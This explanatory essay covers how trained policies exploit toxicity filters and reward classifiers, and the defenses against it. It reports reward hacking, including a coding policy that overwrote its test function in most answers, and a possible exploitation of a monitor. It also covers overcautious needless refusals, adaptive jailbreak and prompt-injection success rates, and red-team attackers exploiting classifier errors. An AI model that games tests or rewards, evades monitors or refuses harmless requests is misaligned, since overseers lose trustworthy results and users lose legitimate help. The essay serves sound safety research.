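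Chatbot safeguards can fail much more often when an attacker can revise an attack and try again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a defense that let through 9.7% of a fixed set of attacks. When an attacker could revise each attack and try up to ten times, 45.0% succeeded. The defense still helped, since the same attacker succeeded 74.3% of the time against the undefended model.

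Much of the increase came from repetition. In a sample of 100 harmful requests, the fixed attacks succeeded on 11. An attacker that made repeated attempts without seeing the chatbot's replies succeeded on 41, and one that could read the replies succeeded on 48. The difference between those two is small enough that it could be due to chance. A policy in training makes many more attempts and receives a score for each one.

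*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Averaged over several defenses for one model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. The paper attributes part of the weakness to adversarial training on too few kinds of attack, much as training on one kind of disguise left Kang and colleagues' detectors open to others. Nasr and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning among other methods, report success rates above 90% against most of 12 defenses. Most of the 12 had originally reported rates near zero. The gap may differ in size for toxicity filters, but they also face a policy that can adapt to them.

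### Filters that interpret meaning

Accent stripping, sound codes and disguise detectors each work only on particular kinds of disguise, so a policy can get past them by switching to another kind while keeping the toxic meaning. If a filter understood a text as well as its human readers did, it would catch any disguise those readers could understand. The policy would then have to give up the toxic meaning to improve its score, which is what the developer wants.

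The explanations in ContiGuard are a step toward such a filter. Vidgen and colleagues also directed a model toward meaning, by having annotators make the smallest edit that would turn a hateful sentence into a harmless one, or the reverse. For example, they replaced the targeted group with the local council. A model can't classify both versions correctly by reacting to the words they share.

Wen and colleagues found that when they added a written analysis of the insinuations to Davinci003's prompt, it could detect toxic replies it had previously missed. But the analysis came from people who already knew the replies were toxic. The result shows the model could follow the reasoning, but not whether it could have found the insinuations without help.

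Language models also make errors that a policy can exploit, such as when the judges accepted empty answers and gibberish. So although a filter based on meaning is likely to be harder to evade by changing how the text is disguised, developers still need to test it against a policy that trains on its scores.

### The cost in false positives

Many tests of these defenses would not reveal a filter that had become too strict. Every sentence in NoisyHate is toxic, so a filter that flagged all unusual spellings could get a perfect score. Ye and colleagues also removed sentences with nonstandard English words before adding the respellings. People who write in dialect often use nonstandard spellings without trying to hide anything, and NoisyHate can't be used to measure how often a repaired filter would flag their writing.

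Vidgen and colleagues measured errors on harmless text using HateCheck, a separate set of test sentences. After one round of retraining, their model recognized 91% of the hateful sentences, but its accuracy on the harmless ones fell to 67%. The final model recognized 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones. By then its training data included the minimally edited pairs, which may have taught it when an apparently hateful sentence was harmless. The extra rounds also gave it more data, so the pairs may not explain all of the improvement.

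Reclaimed slurs, which the services in *Lost in Moderation* wrongly flagged, pose a similar problem. If developers train a filter on disguised spellings of these slurs using only hateful examples, it may wrongly flag harmless uses of those spellings too. Posts like those of the TikTok creator who wrote "le$bean" would then be at greater risk of removal.

A policy trained on the filter also learns to avoid harmless text that the filter wrongly flags, because it loses reward for that text. Welbl and colleagues saw a related effect when filtering training data made their model worse at predicting African-American English.

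### Platform defenses outside the filter

Platforms rely on more than what a post says. Huertas-García and colleagues describe older systems that blocked messages based on how often a user posted or replied. Platforms also compare uploads with databases of banned material, let users report posts, and suspend accounts. These measures can catch an evader whose wording gets past the classifier. For example, Weibo, which also employed human censors, eventually removed about the same share of disguised posts as of originals.

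An ordinary toxicity reward scores a reply from its text, and sometimes the preceding conversation, without an account history or reports from offended readers. A policy that is caught gets a low reward for one sample and then produces another, whereas a person might lose an account and its followers. So a platform may limit human evasion partly through protections that are lost when a developer uses its filter as a reward.

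## What can be done in training to stop a policy exploiting the filter?

A developer sets the policy's reward and so controls how much it gets for disguising content, whereas a platform can't change what its users want to say. The developer's options include the KL penalty, the Qwen team's hybrid reward, training against an adapting opponent, and retraining the filter. Developers can also replace the classifier behind the reward, give its doubtful scores less weight, penalize particular outputs, and check the results with a judge not used in training.

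### A better reward classifier

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained red-teaming attackers, rewarding them more when a classifier scored their exchange with a chatbot as toxic. In one test they used a RoBERTa classifier from Vidgen and colleagues' project.

The attacker learned to exploit the RoBERTa classifier's false positives. For example, it asked Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot with safety training, for ways to harm an invented group called the "Mizs". The chatbot refused, but RoBERTa still gave the exchange a toxicity score of 0.96. The paper prints four such refusals. RoBERTa scored them between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard, a guard model, scored them between 0.00 and 0.02. Attackers trained with two other reinforcement learning methods exploited the same error.

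The refusals repeated parts of the prompt, and the classifier may have reacted to the hostile words in those parts. Lee and colleagues kept it for attacks on GPT-2 and Dolly, two older models without safety training, where refusals were less of an issue. So a classifier can work well enough as a reward with one model and fail with another. If a developer used this classifier to discourage toxicity, it could penalize a policy for politely refusing.

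Replacing RoBERTa with Llama Guard reduced the problem, and many of the new prompts drew replies that complied with a harmful request. But Llama Guard also measured the attackers' success, and some of the published successes look like false positives too, such as a reply about starting a business that sells "alcohol oil cannisters" at an airport, which scored 0.89.

An older experiment suggests how to build a classifier that is harder to exploit. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained attackers to make GPT-3 produce false statements. When they used a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the share of GPT-3's outputs it labeled false rose from 61% to 95%. But the outputs showed no apparent tendency to be false, and many described violent events without making any claim that could be true or false.

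Casper and colleagues then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements as true, false or neither by common knowledge. A classifier trained on these labels led the attacker toward political claims that resembled misinformation. When ChatGPT supplied the labels instead, the reward was easy to exploit again. ChatGPT had agreed with people on only about a quarter of the statements they marked as false.

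The better classifier recognized only 44% of the false statements in a validation test, and many of the resulting outputs were garbled. The evidence that it helped comes mostly from reading examples. Still, the "neither" label addressed the error that the first attacker had exploited. Developers could similarly train a toxicity classifier on refusals, nonsense and quoted insults that the policy itself had produced.

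### Discounting uncertain rewards

A developer can also score each reply with several classifiers and lower the reward when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare ways to do this. The simplest rule takes the average reward, and the most cautious takes the lowest. Between these is a penalty for disagreement:

adjusted reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

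where μ is the average of the classifiers' rewards and σ² is their variance. β is the weight of the KL penalty. In this invented example, three classifiers score a polite reply and an insinuating one, and β is 0.2.

| Reply | Three rewards | Average | Lowest | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Insinuating | 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

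Averaging gives the insinuation a higher reward than the polite reply because two of the classifiers miss it. The other two rules reward the polite reply more. With β at 1, the disagreement penalty lowers the insinuation's reward only to 0.77, which is still more than the polite reply earns.

Hahami and colleagues derive the formula from a worst-case argument. An imaginary adversary may make low rewards seem more likely than the classifiers suggest, but pays a KL charge for doing so. This gives an exact adjusted reward of

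−β log E[exp(−*r*/β)]

where E averages over the possible rewards *r*. If those rewards follow a bell curve, this equals the disagreement penalty. The exact version approaches the average as β grows and the lowest reward as β approaches zero. The paper is theoretical and has no training runs. It also warns that five models give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

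Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a related method on simulated walkers and on agents moving through small grids. Each grid had a goal worth 10 points and one or more traps that paid 4 points but counted as failures. The agent kept five estimates of each action's value and received rewards from three simulated annotators. With the settings used, it ranked actions by

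average value / (1 + disagreement among estimates + disagreement among annotators)

Over the last 100 episodes in the largest grid, an agent trained by a standard method visited traps about 4,290 times. Singha's agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. In the smallest grid, measuring disagreement without using it to discount rewards lowered trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5 per episode, while the full method brought them close to zero.

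The test favored the method because one simulated annotator was much noisier about traps than about anything else, so the annotators disagreed most about the places the agent needed to avoid. The agent may also have avoided traps without doing the task. In the smallest grid, its average true return was −4.0, which is exactly the penalty for using all 40 steps without reaching the goal. A language model that refused every request would similarly avoid toxic replies without being useful.

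*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models using a single reward model, which predicts a range of plausible rewards for each reply. Training gives less weight to replies with a wide range. In the paper's example, four replies answer a request for a brief tip. A good reply earns 8 points, but a padded one mistakenly earns 20 and raises the average to 9. Ordinary training would therefore discourage the good reply and strongly reinforce the padded one.

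Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking on three sets of preference data, one of them about safety. Their mathematical guarantee for the ranges assumes that new replies resemble the examples used to calibrate the model. The guarantee may therefore fail as training leads the policy to produce new kinds of text.

All of these methods depend on a sign of uncertainty. If every classifier gives an insinuation a score of 0.95, the variance is zero and the policy receives the full reward. Discounting could also penalize harmless text that classifiers disagree about, such as reclaimed slurs or writing in a minority dialect.

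### Removing the features a policy exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, look for the exploit after training has finished. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect replies to the same prompts from the model before and after reinforcement learning. Train a new reward model to pick out the trained model's replies, so that its scores reflect what training reinforced.
2. Split the new model's score into contributions from many internal features, such as stock refusals or hedging phrases.
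3. Take 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking and find the features that contribute unusually much to their scores.
4. Train the policy again with a reward that leaves out those features or penalizes them.

For step 3, they compute

(average contribution on hacked examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation

and select features that raise the reward on hacked examples and score above 2. The best of their four repair methods on most measures subtracts the selected features' contribution from the reward.

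They tested it on three problems. The first used an artificial proxy reward alongside a known true reward, the second was a preference for long answers, and the third was excessive refusal.

| Measure | Before repair | Stronger KL penalty | Exploited features penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between proxy and true reward | 1.86 | 1.42 | 0.41 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 23.4% | 18.2% | 8.2% |
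| Harmful prompts refused | 89.8% | 88.2% | 91.2% |

The refusal result is the most relevant, because a policy rewarded only for passing a guard model can also learn to refuse nearly everything. The repair removed most of the needless refusals without making the model answer harmful requests more often. The features selected for this problem included seven for explicit refusals, seven for hedging and five for safety phrases.

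A developer using the method against hidden toxicity would first need people to identify disguised toxic replies. The reward could still favor a tactic missing from those examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that the method can repair the reward only after a flawed training run. The reconstructed reward is another imperfect proxy. Its rank correlation with the original was 0.81 to 0.89 in their tests, so the policy could exploit its errors in the second round of training.

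### Penalties for known bad patterns

Simple rules can catch some failures. In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained language models mainly on mathematics and gave a reward of −1 to any answer that was repetitive, too long, garbled or written in a mixture of languages. The policy also produced fluent text that made little sense, so the researchers added more rules for low-quality text and a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is according to a language model.

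A ban lowers the reward for one pattern and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. If another shortcut still gets a high reward, its replies now score further above the average, so training reinforces them more strongly. Something similar happened to Roth and colleagues' policy when they banned very short sentences and contrast phrases, since many of its other shortcuts remained.

For a toxicity reward, a perplexity filter would probably catch gibberish and many odd spellings because they are improbable text. Sarcasm, euphemism and stock refusals would usually pass because they are ordinary language. If the message reward still favors a toxic meaning, blocking surface disguises such as odd spellings could push the policy toward insinuation, which is harder for classifiers to detect.

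The rules also have false positives. Mixing languages may be a sign of failure in an English mathematics answer, but bilingual people often write that way. If a developer copied the rule against it into a chatbot's reward, the chatbot could learn not to mix languages when replying to them.

### Penalizing or discarding flagged outputs

When a second system flags an output as suspicious, the developer can penalize that output or leave it out of the update. *RewardUQ* (2026) finds the same two approaches in earlier work on uncertain rewards.

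A benchmark of LeetCode programming problems compared countermeasures. It had a loophole that let the policy, Qwen3-4B, overwrite the function that tested its code. Before training, the model used or attempted this trick in 0.09% of its answers. After training with the loophole open and no countermeasure, it cheated in about 79% of its answers to the test problems.

The researchers then added monitors to flag cheating. With a perfect monitor, penalizing flagged answers kept cheating at about 0%, while discarding them left it at 0.9%. Discarded answers don't affect the update, so they don't train the policy to avoid cheating. Training could also still reward related habits, such as overwriting the test function in an answer that was already correct. Across all runs, including those with imperfect monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and one with penalties.

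When the monitor flagged honest work, penalizing the answer did more damage than discarding it. A penalty teaches the policy to avoid whatever the honest answer contained, whereas discarding only wastes the answer. At the same monitor accuracy, policies trained with discarding scored about 2.3 percentage points higher on the coding task. A language model used as the monitor was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on its judgments still limited cheating, but the policy learned noticeably less about coding.

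A penalty must also be large enough. In one failed run, a caught cheat earned 0.5, an uncaught one earned 3.5, and an honest wrong answer earned 0.5. The monitor missed 10% of cheats, so cheating earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which was more than a wrong answer earned. Lowering the reward for a caught cheat to −0.5 would bring the average down to −0.1, although a harsher penalty also makes each false alarm more costly.

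Applying these results to toxicity is an inference. Running the original tests shows exactly which code cheated, but no such test exists for an insinuation. The monitor would have to be people or a different classifier, because the classifier that supplies the reward can't flag what it misses. The 10% miss rate was also simulated, with errors that didn't depend on the wording. A toxicity classifier misses particular kinds of text, so a policy could raise the miss rate by writing more text of those kinds.

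In one of the coding runs, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the language model monitoring them was much less accurate on long answers. The policy may have learned to exploit the monitor as well as the loophole, but there were too few runs to be sure.

### Held-out judges and human raters

A developer can detect exploitation of the reward classifier by also scoring samples with a held-out judge, both before training and at intervals during it. If both scores improve, the policy is probably becoming less toxic. If the classifier's score keeps improving while the judge's score stalls or worsens, the policy is probably exploiting the classifier. Hahami and colleagues call this kind of divergence the "canonical signature of reward hacking".

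The change in the gap matters more than its size, because one judge may be stricter than the other. But evasion can increase even while the gap shrinks. The Qwen team's two judges moved closer together after hybrid training, although WildGuard probably passed a larger share of the replies that Qwen3-235B rated unsafe. The evasion rate among toxic replies is therefore worth tracking alongside the average scores.

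The comparison fails when the two classifiers share a blind spot. This is more likely if they learned from the same comments, started from the same pretrained model or relied on labels from related models. Perspective, for example, missed nearly all the toxic replies from the policy Wen and colleagues trained, so a developer who used it as the held-out judge would have seen almost no toxicity.

Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it on disguised toxic texts that people have already labeled. If it misses most of them, its agreement with the reward classifier is little evidence that the classifier is right. The labeled set should also include harmless text, since a judge that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

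People can find tactics that no classifier recognizes, but they can read only a sample. If 2% of a policy's replies are toxic and undetected, the chance that a random sample of 150 contains at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Raters may also miss a code word they don't know, or disagree about what a reply implies. In Casper and colleagues' study, two people gave the same label to only 60.5% of the statements. Reading replies on which the classifiers disagree finds problems with less work, but raters still need a random sample to find the toxicity that all the classifiers miss.

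A held-out judge also loses some of its value each time developers use it to choose between training runs, because picking the best score favors policies that happen to exploit the judge's errors. Developers can reduce this risk by saving a second judge, or a fresh set of human ratings, for the final evaluation.
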